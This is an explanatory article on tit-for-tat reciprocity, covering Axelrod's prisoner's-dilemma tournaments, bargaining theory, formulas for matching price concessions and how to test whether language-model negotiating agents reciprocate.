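# Tit-for-tat reciprocity in repeated bargaining: what the principle predicts, and whether language-model agents follow it

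## Tit-for-tat, concessions and the two meanings of "repeated"

Tit-for-tat is a rule for dealing with the same partner many times. A player cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the partner did on the previous move. This is a simple form of reciprocity, which means responding to the other side's behavior in kind. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the rule famous after he invited experts, around 1980, to submit computer programs for a contest in a game of cooperation and defection. As Axelrod recounts on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and won, and then won a second, larger tournament. Negotiation researchers later applied the rule to haggling, where the moves are prices and a concession takes the place of cooperation. Its success in Axelrod's game does not guarantee that it describes haggling well, by people or machines,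 because the two activities differ in structure.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Axelrod's game was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Two traders who swap sealed parcels by post face roughly the same choice, since each can send either the promised goods or something worthless.

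If the game is played only once, defecting is better whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes a player's incentives, because defecting in one round may lead to losses in later rounds. Here is a short run of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same pair plays the same game many times. One player follows tit-for-tat and the other occasionally defects.

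| Round | Tit-for-tat player | Partner | Points (tit-for-tat player, partner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |

The partner gains 2 points by defecting in round 2. But to restore mutual cooperation, the partner has to cooperate in round 4 while the tit-for-tat player is still retaliating, and scores nothing for that round. Both finish with 12 points, whereas five rounds of mutual cooperation would have given each of them 15.

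With these payoffs, nobody can do better against tit-for-tat than to cooperate every time, provided the chance of another round is at least two in three. Let *w* be the probability that each round is followed by another. Always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns an expected total of 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − *w*). Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which is less than cooperating earns whenever *w* is above 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²), which is less than steady cooperation earns only when *w* is above 2/3.

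The argument fails if both players can foresee which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both have reason to defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure cooperation in the last, so both have reason to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. In experiments, people often cooperate even when they know how many rounds there will be.

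### Haggling over a bicycle

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let language models buy and sell their second-hand belongings for a week. One buyer's agent advertised for a bicycle and gave a budget of up to $100. A seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repair for about $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent came down to $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

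This is bargaining by alternating offers, in which the two sides take turns proposing a deal until one accepts or the talks end. The seller opened at $75 and the buyer at $55. The seller then dropped to $65, which was a concession, meaning an offer that is worse for the side making it than its previous offer. The buyer also gave up $10 by accepting $65.

The buyer and the seller each have a reservation price, the worst price at which they would still rather deal than walk away. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, describes it as the point at which the best option outside the negotiation becomes preferable to continuing. When the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's, the range between them is the bargaining zone, and both sides gain from a deal at any price inside it. When the buyer's is lower, they will not reach a deal unless at least one reservation price changes.

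Negotiators usually keep these limits to themselves. The bicycle's buyer was unusual in naming a figure, and the seller's agent named none. Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel with different mixes of models, and in another run a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. If the agents respected their owners' wishes, and if $100 really was the most the buyer would pay, the bargaining zone ran at least from $38 to $100, and $65 was one of many prices both owners could have accepted.

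Haggling takes time largely because each side's limit is hidden from the other. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, a procedure that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, compare to haggling in street markets and bazaars. If both players lose by waiting and each knows exactly how impatient the other is, then under Rubinstein's main assumptions perfectly rational players settle on the first offer, so there are no concessions to reciprocate. Actual bargainers know less about each other. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) treats the hidden limits, the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, as a central challenge of any negotiation. A concession is then one of the few clues to where the other side's limit might be.

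Many negotiations also have a deadline. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) had software agents bargain over freight rates for at most twelve turns, six for each side, and a pair that had not agreed by then got no deal. In *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker explain that a deadline creates a dilemma, because accepting the current offer may mean missing a better one, but waiting too long may leave both sides with nothing.

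In bargaining, tit-for-tat means matching the other side's last concession, so a bargainer answers a $10 concession with one of roughly $10 and a refusal to concede with a refusal. The rules of the exchange determine how harsh that refusal can be. In the procedure that Binmore and colleagues study, past offers bind nobody, so a seller who had come down to $65 could go back up to $75. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ruled out such retreats, and an agent that tried one forfeited that negotiation. Where offers can move in only one direction, repeating the last offer is the harshest response available. Unlike a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, who can inflict a loss on the other player in the current round, a stubborn seller can only withhold a gain, and risks losing the sale.

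### Several offers, or several deals

The word "repeated" has two meanings in this field that are easily confused. Binmore and colleagues call a single negotiation "a repeated exchange of offers". Muthoo (2009), in *Repeated Bargaining Situations*, uses the word only for a series of separate bargaining situations between the same two players, such as those in a marriage. Rachmilevitch's examples in *Repeated bargaining* (2017) include firms and labour unions, which periodically negotiate wages and conditions. The bicycle sale was repeated only in the first sense, because the two sides exchanged several offers. If the same pair had gone on to trade a lamp and then a bookcase, their bargaining would also have been repeated in the second sense.

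The difference is when the payoffs arrive. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, point out that in a standard bargaining model the agreement alone determines what each side gets, whereas in a repeated game every period brings its own payoff and the total depends on the whole history. When the seller's agent came down to $65, the buyer had not yet gained anything, and the concession would have been worth nothing to either side if the talks had then collapsed.

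Reciprocity is limited in bargaining because an accepted offer ends the game. If a buyer opens at $55, refuses to move through several rounds of concessions by the seller, and finally takes the bike for $56, the seller may feel badly treated but has no later move in which to respond. Busch and Wen use this to explain why strategies that depend on the past have much less force in Rubinstein's bargaining game than in a repeated game. They argue that because acceptance cannot be punished, a player will accept any offer at least as good as what rejecting it would bring.

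Busch and Wen built a hybrid to study the case in between. Two parties bargain over a stream of income, and after every rejected offer they play one round of another game, which settles their payoffs for that period. If that game is one version of the prisoner's dilemma and the parties are patient enough, many different agreements become possible, because each side can reward or punish the other while the talks go on. In another version, where betraying a cooperator is more tempting and more damaging, immediate agreement is the only possible outcome. The outcome depends on whether the interim game lets the parties reward each other without giving up more than they are willing to.

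A series of deals is closer to Axelrod's game than a series of offers within one negotiation. It leaves more direct room for reciprocity because each deal has its own payoff, which both sides can remember. A trader who pushed a partner to the limit on price in March may find that the partner refuses to concede in April, much as a defection in round 2 brings retaliation in round 3.

The resemblance has limits. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to treating the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of bargaining. In a bargaining problem, both sides prefer any of several agreements to none, but they disagree about which one to choose. The prisoner's dilemma offers no such choice. In Fearon's view, it is a better model of the next stage, when each side decides whether to honour the terms. Fearon's subject is treaties between states, but the parcels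 full of bricks are also an example of this later stage, since the traders had already agreed what to send. Fearon also finds that a long future makes cheating less attractive but can delay agreement, because the parties will have to live with the terms for longer and so may hold out for better ones.

A long relationship does not have to produce reciprocity either. In Rachmilevitch's model, two players divide a new pie of random size in each period, with the proposer chosen at random. While they disagree over one pie, they lose every new one. In the equilibrium Rachmilevitch derives, the proposer takes all of any pie smaller than half the average. The other player accepts this because they would lose more in a dispute than the pie is worth. The players take later deals into account, but neither responds to the other's past conduct. Rachmilevitch considers only strategies that ignore history,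 and suspects but does not prove that the game has no other equilibria.

### Three kinds of artificial negotiator

Software negotiators are built in three different ways. In the oldest, a programmer writes the rule. *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, by Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, describes an agent of this kind, the Nice Tit for Tat Agent, which cooperates at first and then responds in kind. It reached the finals of the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between negotiating programs. NegMAS, a software library for simulated negotiations, includes a similar program called *NaiveTitForTatNegotiator*. Setting its "kindness" to zero gives standard tit-for-tat, and a positive value makes it concede faster. A programmed rule need not be reciprocal. The simplest agent in the freight tournament used a time-dependent tactic.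 It opened near its target price and then conceded in ever smaller steps as time passed, whatever the other side had offered.

Other developers have the agent learn a bargaining rule by reinforcement learning instead of writing one themselves. The agent tries moves, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the moves that earned more. Two of the freight agents learned this way, with a reward that ran from 0 for the worst price the agent could accept to 1 for its target. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lists earlier examples, including networks that trained against copies of themselves.

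A language-model agent reads the state of the negotiation and chooses its next move, following instructions in ordinary language. In the bicycle sale, Anthropic wrote these instructions after a short interview with each agent's owner, and the buyer asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy. Firms already use automated negotiators, and *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* cites Facebook Marketplace and Walmart's procurement as examples. Some language-model agents are also trained with rewards. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes one that learned to bargain this way.

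For all of these agents, following tit-for-tat means behaving as the rule prescribes, whether or not the agent mentions it. With a programmed negotiator, one can often check this by reading the code. A reward-trained agent has no such code to inspect, and if it reciprocates, it does so because reciprocating earned reward against the opponents it met in training. A language model's statements are poor evidence of how it will behave, since it may promise to match every concession and then fail to, or match them all while talking about something else. Its instructions are not much better evidence. Some owners in *Project Deal* told their agents to bargain aggressively, and Anthropic found that this had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, on what buyers paid or, after allowing for higher asking prices, on what sellers received.

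To test whether an agent follows tit-for-tat, experimenters have to change the other side's behaviour and see how the agent responds. A negotiator that follows tit-for-tat is a matcher, which concedes to a conceder and holds firm against a hardliner. A conceder gives ground steadily to everyone, and a hardliner never does. A matcher and a conceder may look alike against a generous partner, so experimenters often use a scripted opponent, whose moves they fix in advance, and have it stop conceding. The bicycle sale had no such control, so the two sides' matching $10 concessions don't show that either agent was following tit-for-tat. The seller's agent had proposed splitting the difference, and meeting at the midpoint between two offers requires equal steps from both sides whatever rule they follow.

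## Computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Psychologists published hundreds of articles on the prisoner's dilemma in the 1960s and 1970s, but most of their subjects were new to the formal game. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) found that this research offered little help in playing well, so he held a contest between programs submitted by experts. Each program could use the earlier moves in a match to choose its next one.

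### The first tournament

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs. Each program played 200 moves against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, a program that cooperated at random half the time. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that never cooperated would score 200 each. Axelrod ran the contest five times and ranked the programs by their average points per match. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) reports that tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, came first with an average of 504.

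Eight of the programs were "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that is never the first to defect, though for this tournament he also counted programs that defected first only in the last few moves. They took the top eight places, averaging 472 to 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned close to 600 points in games against one another, and there were enough of them for these games to raise their averages well above the rest.

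The nice programs did about equally well against each other, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the rest, especially a program by Leslie Downing. Downing's program kept a running estimate of how often its partner cooperated after it had cooperated and after it had defected, then made whichever choice promised the better long-run score. It initially assumed that its partner would respond the same way to both, so it defected on its first two moves. Tit-for-tat punished those defections and rewarded cooperation, which soon shifted the program's estimates in favour of cooperating, and tit-for-tat scored 597 points in this pairing. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores, in which six of the other nice programs earned only 158 to 309 points against Downing's program. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who entered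 tit-for-tat.) Without Downing's program, the recalculated averages put the third-place program first with about 509 points and tit-for-tat second with 498.

Axelrod called such programs kingmakers, and acknowledged how much the result depended on which programs were entered. At least three programs that nobody entered would have beaten tit-for-tat. One was a version of Downing's program with a more optimistic opening assumption, which would have averaged 542. Another was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and would have averaged 532. Axelrod had mailed tit-for-two-tats to the contestants as an example of how to write an entry.

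### The second tournament and the simulated generations

Axelrod sent this analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second contest, so entrants could draw on the lessons of the first. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports 62 entrants from six countries, many of them computer hobbyists. Including RANDOM, 63 programs competed.

The main rule change in the second tournament was to match length. Players in the first tournament knew that move 200 was the last, which gave them a reason to defect near the end. For the second, Axelrod announced that a match had a 0.346% chance of ending after each move. He drew five lengths in advance, ranging from 63 to 308 moves and averaging 151, and used the same five for every pair. Two players who always cooperated with each other would therefore each average 453 points a match.

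Contestants could submit a program someone else had written, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat. It won again, with 434.7 points to the runner-up's 433.9. Some of the programs made random choices, so luck could have decided so small a margin. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code of the entries and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program played much like tit-for-tat, but it could break out of a cycle of retaliation and stopped cooperating with partners that seemed to be choosing at random. The 1980 runner-up usually finished much lower, averaging twelfth place.

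Some entrants had concluded from the first round that forgiveness improves a program's score, and others that forgiving programs would be easy to exploit. David Gladstein's entry, TESTER, defected on its first move to test its partner's response. If the partner ever defected, TESTER cooperated once and then played tit-for-tat, but against a partner that did not retaliate, it soon began defecting on every other move. Tit-for-two-tats never retaliated against this pattern, since the defections never came two in a row. The biologist John Maynard Smith had entered tit-for-two-tats, which could have won the first tournament but finished 24th in the second. TESTER finished 46th, because many other programs did retaliate.

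Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. Every program began with an equal share of a population. Its share in each new generation was proportional to its previous share multiplied by its average score against the previous mix. By the fiftieth generation, the programs from the bottom third of the tournament had almost disappeared. Paul Harrington's entry, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. It then declined as those programs died out, and was extinct by the thousandth generation. Tit-for-tat had the largest share throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end. The simulation added no new programs, so it tested tit-for-tat only against different mixtures of the same 62 rivals.

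### How tit-for-tat wins without outscoring anyone

Axelrod attributed the victories to four properties. Tit-for-tat is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It is also provocable, because it answers a defection with one of its own, which tit-for-two-tats failed to do against TESTER. It is forgiving, since it returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does. James Friedman's program in the first tournament was nice and provocable but never cooperated again after a single defection, and it averaged 473, near the bottom of the nice group. Tit-for-tat is also clear, so a partner that adapts to its opponent can easily discover that cooperation is the best response.

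The evidence for niceness is the strongest of the four, since all but one of the top fifteen programs in the second tournament were nice and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not. The evidence for clarity is weaker. Axelrod observed that some elaborate programs looked random to their partners, which then stopped cooperating, but short programs did no better on average than long ones.

None of these properties lets tit-for-tat beat its partner in a match. The two players' scores differ only in rounds where one defects and the other cooperates, when the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator none. Tit-for-tat answers each of its partner's defections with one defection on the next move, so it eventually recovers every 5-point loss unless the partner defects on the final move. It therefore finishes each match either level or exactly 5 points behind.

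Tit-for-tat can still win a tournament that counts total points. A program that exploits its partners may win many matches by a wide margin but score poorly when both sides keep retaliating. Tit-for-tat gave up a few points in many matches but scored close to the full cooperative total with most of its partners. Axelrod therefore advised players not to be envious. In a game where both sides can gain, he argued, players should compare their score with what someone else could have scored against the same partner, rather than with the partner's score.

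### When tit-for-tat is the best reply to itself

Because a tournament's result depends on who enters, Axelrod asked whether one player could gain by doing something different if everybody else played tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the other player's last move, so a player facing it is always in one of two situations. Tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, because the match is beginning or the player has just cooperated, or it is about to defect. At least one best plan makes the same choice every time the same situation returns, so only three plans need to be considered: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating.

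Let *w* again be the chance that each round is followed by another. Against tit-for-tat, a player earns the same by playing tit-for-tat as by always cooperating, so tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself when neither permanent defection nor alternating between defection and cooperation earns more. By the earlier calculation, permanent defection earns no more if *w* is at least 1/2, and alternation earns no more if *w* is at least 2/3. Alternation is harder to deter because a player who cooperates right after defecting scores nothing for only one round before the partner cooperates again and can be exploited.

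| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 14.0 |

These are expected total points against tit-for-tat. In the middle row, the future matters enough to deter permanent defection but not alternation.

The two thresholds depend on the payoffs. Tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself when both *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), where *T* is the payoff to a lone defector, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection and *S* the payoff to a lone cooperator.

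Permanent defection is also a best reply to itself, whatever the value of *w*, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who never does. A single tit-for-tat player who joins a population of defectors therefore does slightly worse than they do, but a small group can do better. When *w* is 0.9, two defectors earn 10 points each from their encounter, a tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a defector, and two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. If a share *p* of each tit-for-tat player's encounters are with other tit-for-tat players, the group earns more than the defectors when 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) is greater than 10, or when *p* is above 1/21 (just under 5%).

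### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

All these calculations assume that players never defect by accident. A match in the first tournament gives an idea of what happens when they do. Johann Joss entered a version of tit-for-tat that defected 10% of the time when it would otherwise have cooperated. In the match against tit-for-tat that Axelrod prints, its first such defection came on move 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated on move 7, Joss's program retaliated on move 8, and the two took turns defecting. Another random defection on move 25 left both defecting for the rest of the match. The final score was 241 to 236, when steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

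Those defections were part of Joss's design, but accidental ones have the same effect. In the table below, both players mean to cooperate in round 2, but the first defects by mistake. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the first player's move on the left.

| Round | Both play tit-for-tat | Both play generous tit-for-tat, and the second forgives at once | Both play win-stay, lose-shift |
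|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, C | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Two tit-for-tat players keep alternating until the match ends or one of them makes another mistake. While they alternate, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If accidental defections and accidental cooperations are equally common, then over a long enough match the pair spends a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player then averages 2.25 points a round, however rare the mistakes are.

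Axelrod recognised the problem and compared it to a family feud. He suggested that it might be better to return "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". In the early 1990s Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied rules of this type under the name generous tit-for-tat. A generous player always answers cooperation with cooperation, and forgives some defections at random by cooperating after them. If the chance of forgiving is one in three, two generous players will retaliate twice between them, on average, before one of them ends the cycle.

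A player who forgives too often can be exploited. Suppose the match is very long and the generous player forgives each defection with probability *g*. The same two challengers as before, permanent defection and alternation, limit how large *g* can be. Permanent defection earns 5 points when the player forgives and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*g* per round. This exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation if *g* is above 1/2. Alternation earns 5 points in one round and an average of 3*g* in the next, which exceeds the 6 points from two rounds of cooperation if *g* is above 1/3. The player can therefore forgive with a probability of at most 1/3 without making exploitation worthwhile.

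Win-stay, lose-shift repairs a mistake without relying on chance. A player repeats the last move after scoring 5 or 3, and switches after scoring 1 or 0. After the slip in round 2, the first player has scored 5 and defects again, while the second has scored 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1 in round 3, so both switch back to cooperation. Rapoport and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which Nowak and Sigmund found that this rule outperformed tit-for-tat. Unlike tit-for-tat, however, it is weak against a permanent defector, because it returns to cooperation every second round. With Axelrod's payoffs, the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, and the larger payoff comes first.

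Knight and colleagues measured how mistakes would have changed the second tournament. When each intended move had a 1% chance of being reversed, cooperation across the field fell from 75% of moves to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten, while Borufsen's program finished tenth. More forgiving programs did not always do better, since the winner cooperated on only 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues add that the comparison is a little unfair, because the entrants would probably have written different programs if they had known moves could go wrong.

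### How much depends on the design of the tournament

Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit-for-tat's success depended on three choices that Axelrod never justified: the format of the contest, the criterion for winning and the payoffs.

To test the format, they took the scores from the first tournament and imagined a two-stage contest. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42% of the contests, more often than any other program, but won only 11%. The program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, second in the original ranking, won 30%, and the sixth-ranked program won 25%.

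In the score table, each of these two beat tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595 by cooperating for 198 moves and then defecting on the last two, which may explain why they did so well. Such a small advantage hardly matters in a mixed field, but it can decide a final between programs that otherwise cooperate throughout. When Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight nice programs, tit-for-tat tied for last place, although by the published scores it was only about 4 points behind the winner out of nearly 4,800. The advantage of defecting late came from knowing when the match would end, which Axelrod prevented in the second tournament. The reanalysis does not change the finding about niceness, since nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage contests.

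Ranking programs by matches won instead of points has a more drastic effect, putting tit-for-tat last with no wins. The program with the most wins had finished outside the top ten on points, and the two rankings were unrelated across the field. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between matches won and points scored.

They also complain that Axelrod never defined what it means to play effectively. He does define it in the book, as getting the highest score over all of one's interactions. He adds that a player who cares only about beating the partner is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because one side's gain is then the other's loss and permanent defection is always best. Counting wins therefore changes the game as well as the measure of success. Points are the better measure for a trader, who gains nothing from a bad deal just because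 the other side did worse.

Rapoport and colleagues' objection about payoffs is harder to answer. They cite a version of the game in which a lone defector gains 50, a lone cooperator loses 50, and each player gains 1 from mutual cooperation or loses 1 from mutual defection. People cooperated in only about 27% of their choices in this version, compared with 77% in the most cooperative of the seven versions in the same experiments. Axelrod's formulas put both thresholds for *w* at 49/51, or about 0.96, so tit-for-tat can still be a best reply to itself if the match is likely to be long. But it loses 50 points in its first encounter with a defector, as much as it gains from 50 rounds of mutual cooperation. Rapoport and colleagues conjecture that tit-for-tat might lose a tournament with even more extreme payoffs. They did not run one, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different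 payoffs produced different winners.

In his book, Axelrod proves that no strategy is best against every partner when the future matters enough, and he warns that the results of a single tournament are not definitive. But he also calls tit-for-tat "a very robust rule" and recommends reciprocity to legislators, businesses and governments. To support the claim of robustness, he recalculated the second tournament six times, each time giving five times as much weight to a different part of the field. Tit-for-tat won five of these and came second in the other. However, all six used the original programs and payoffs.

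Knight and colleagues also added new strategies to the original field. When they added four at a time, in every possible combination from a pool of 209, tit-for-tat still won 75% of the time. They attribute this partly to the 1980 entrants, many of whom had read about tit-for-tat's first victory and designed their programs to cooperate with it. When all 209 newcomers entered at once, tit-for-tat did not make the top sixteen. Most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by computer, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents.

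## What tit-for-tat predicts when the moves are prices

Copying a partner is simple in the prisoner's dilemma because each player has only two moves. A price can change by any amount, so a negotiator who wants to copy a concession must first decide what counts as an equal one. If a buyer raises an offer from 100 to 110, a seller asking 200 could come down by 10, matching the amount, or by about 18, roughly matching the percentage. The two rules lead to different final prices.

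### Three ways to match a concession

Sierra, Faratin and Jennings wrote formulas for both rules, and for a third that uses offers from further back, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* (1997). They modelled software agents that buy services from one another. Their main example was British Telecom's procedure for quoting the price of a new network, in which agents for the sales, design, legal and surveying departments had to agree on who would do what and when. They recommended imitation to protect an agent from exploitation when it is under little pressure to reach a deal.

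| Tactic | The agent's next offer |
|---|---|
| Absolute tit-for-tat | *x* + (*p* − *q*) |
| Relative tit-for-tat | *x* × *p*/*q* |
| Averaged tit-for-tat | *x* × *r*/*q* |

Here *x* is the agent's own last offer, *q* is the other side's latest offer, and *p* is the other side's offer before that. The averaged rule replaces *p* with *r*, an offer from further back. The window is the number of moves between *r* and *q*. With a window of one, the averaged and relative rules are the same. The formulas work for both buyers and sellers. When a buyer goes from 100 to 110, *p* − *q* is −10 and the seller asks for 10 less. When a seller comes down from 200 to 190, *p* − *q* is 10 and the buyer offers 10 more.

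An agent never offers a price outside its own limits, so if the formula gives a seller a price below its reservation price, the seller asks for the reservation price instead. Sierra and colleagues also let the agent copy a move from several turns ago, and in the absolute version they add or subtract a random amount to keep agents from getting stuck.

The averaged formula above comes from *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, a 1998 paper by the same three researchers, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings. The 1997 version contains a misprint, which with a window of two makes the agent compare an offer with itself and never respond. The corrected formula still makes the agent respond on every turn to the whole change over the window rather than the average change, so with a window of two it responds to most concessions twice.

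### Where the offers meet

Suppose a buyer opens at 100 and raises the offer by 10 each turn, and a seller opens at 200 and matches the buyer's concessions. Each side follows Sierra and colleagues in accepting any offer that is at least as good for it as the one it was about to make. The averaged rule below has a window of two. The window is not yet full at the seller's second offer, so the seller uses the relative rule for that offer.

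| Buyer's offer | Seller's reply, absolute | Seller's reply, relative | Seller's reply, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 110 | 190 | 181.8 | 181.8 |
| 120 | 180 | 166.7 | 151.5 |
| 130 | 170 | 153.8 | accepts 130 |
| 140 | 160 | 142.9, which the buyer accepts | |
| 150 | accepts 150 | | |

Under absolute matching, the seller lowers its offer by the same amount that the buyer raises its own, so the two offers always total 300 after the seller's reply. If they meet at a single price, that price must be half of 300, or 150, which is the midpoint of the opening offers.

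Relative matching keeps the product of the two offers constant instead. The seller's next offer times *q* equals its last offer times *p*, so the product stays at 100 × 200, or 20,000. The offers can meet only at the square root of 20,000, about 141.4. The deal in the table is slightly higher because the buyer moved in steps of 10 and passed that point.

The constant product means that relative matching favours the buyer, even when the buyer does the matching. A tenth of the seller's price is more money than a tenth of the buyer's lower offer. Faratin and colleagues discovered this when buyers did better than sellers in their simulations, whichever tactic they used. They had expected equal results. When they replaced the imitative tactics with ones that based concessions on elapsed time, most of the gap disappeared. The rest disappeared when they stopped having the buyer always make the first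 offer.

Lee and Chang (2008), in *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations*, proved that a seller who uses the relative rule reaches the midpoint before the buyer does. In the example above, the seller's price is 150 when the buyer has offered only 133.3, so the seller has given up 50 in return for 33.3. In Lee and Chang's own example, the opening offers are 300 and 100, and the buyer rises by 10 each turn. A seller using the relative rule sells at 171, and one using an averaged rule with a window of three sells at 130, both below the midpoint of 200. Lee and Chang conclude that neither rule really gives tit for tat. The relative rule is still in use, however, and Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives it as the tit-for-tat strategy for negotiation.

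Percentages also depend on what the price includes. If both sides add a fixed delivery charge of 50, the opening offers become 150 and 250, and relative matching leads to about 193.6. Subtracting the charge leaves 143.6, compared with 141.4 when the offers exclude delivery, although the goods and the bargainers are the same. Absolute matching gives 150 before delivery in both cases.

Under the absolute and relative rules, the size of the buyer's steps doesn't affect where the offers meet. Five steps of 10 and a single step of 50 both bring an absolute matcher to 150, and no sequence of offers will get a lower price from that seller. If the buyer loses by waiting, the best reply is therefore to offer the midpoint immediately. Patience helps more against an averaged matcher, because the seller answers a jump from 100 to 140 as one large concession but counts several small concessions repeatedly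 in its calculation.

The opening offer does affect the price. If the seller opens at 260 instead of 200, absolute matching leads to 180, so the seller gains 30 by adding 60 to the first price, even though the buyer matches every concession. Tit-for-tat protects a bargainer from conceding alone, but it takes the first two offers as the starting point, whether or not they are fair. Relative matching reduces the effect of a high opening, giving a price of 161.2 in this case, but increases the effect of a low one. A buyer who opens at 50 against a seller's 200 pays 125 under the absolute rule and 100 under the relative rule.

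An extreme opening can also prevent a deal. Suppose the buyer will pay at most 170. The buyer's offers rise from 100 to 170 and stop, while the seller who opened at 260 comes down to 190. If the seller strictly matches concessions, it then stops too. The talks fail even if the seller would have accepted 120, because the midpoint of the opening offers, 180, is outside the bargaining zone. A buyer who hears the seller's price first can prevent this by opening lower, at 40 if the target is 150. The matching rule does not specify that first offer, and Sierra and colleagues leave the agent to learn it from experience.

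### Somebody has to concede first

In Axelrod's tournaments, tit-for-tat began by cooperating, so two copies of it cooperated from the start. But when two agents match each other's price concessions, neither has conceded anything after the opening offers, so under the formulas each repeats its offer. Sierra and colleagues note that two tit-for-tat agents might negotiate forever without a time limit.

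The program therefore needs another rule for its first concession. In Lee and Chang's example, the seller takes 10 off the second offer. Faratin and colleagues had their agents concede by a formula based on time until there was enough behaviour to imitate. After one side concedes, two absolute matchers keep returning each other's concessions until their offers meet, so the size of the first concession sets the pace of the whole negotiation.

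A single refusal can stop the concessions again. Suppose two absolute matchers have reached 120 and 190 in steps of 10, and the seller mistakenly repeats 190 instead of coming down to 180. The buyer sees no concession and stays at 120, so the seller stays at 190, and neither moves again. Two tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma lost only part of their score after a mistake, but these bargainers get nothing because they never reach a deal.

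A generous matcher, which sometimes concedes even when the other side did not, would restart the talks. The random amount in the absolute formula can also restart them. As in the prisoner's dilemma, generosity can be exploited, because a hardliner who waits long enough collects all these unreturned concessions.

### Whose measure of a concession

A price cut of 10 costs the seller 10 and saves the buyer 10, so the two sides can easily agree on how large a concession it is. Many negotiations also cover delivery dates, guarantees and quality, where a concession may help one side much more than it hurts the other.

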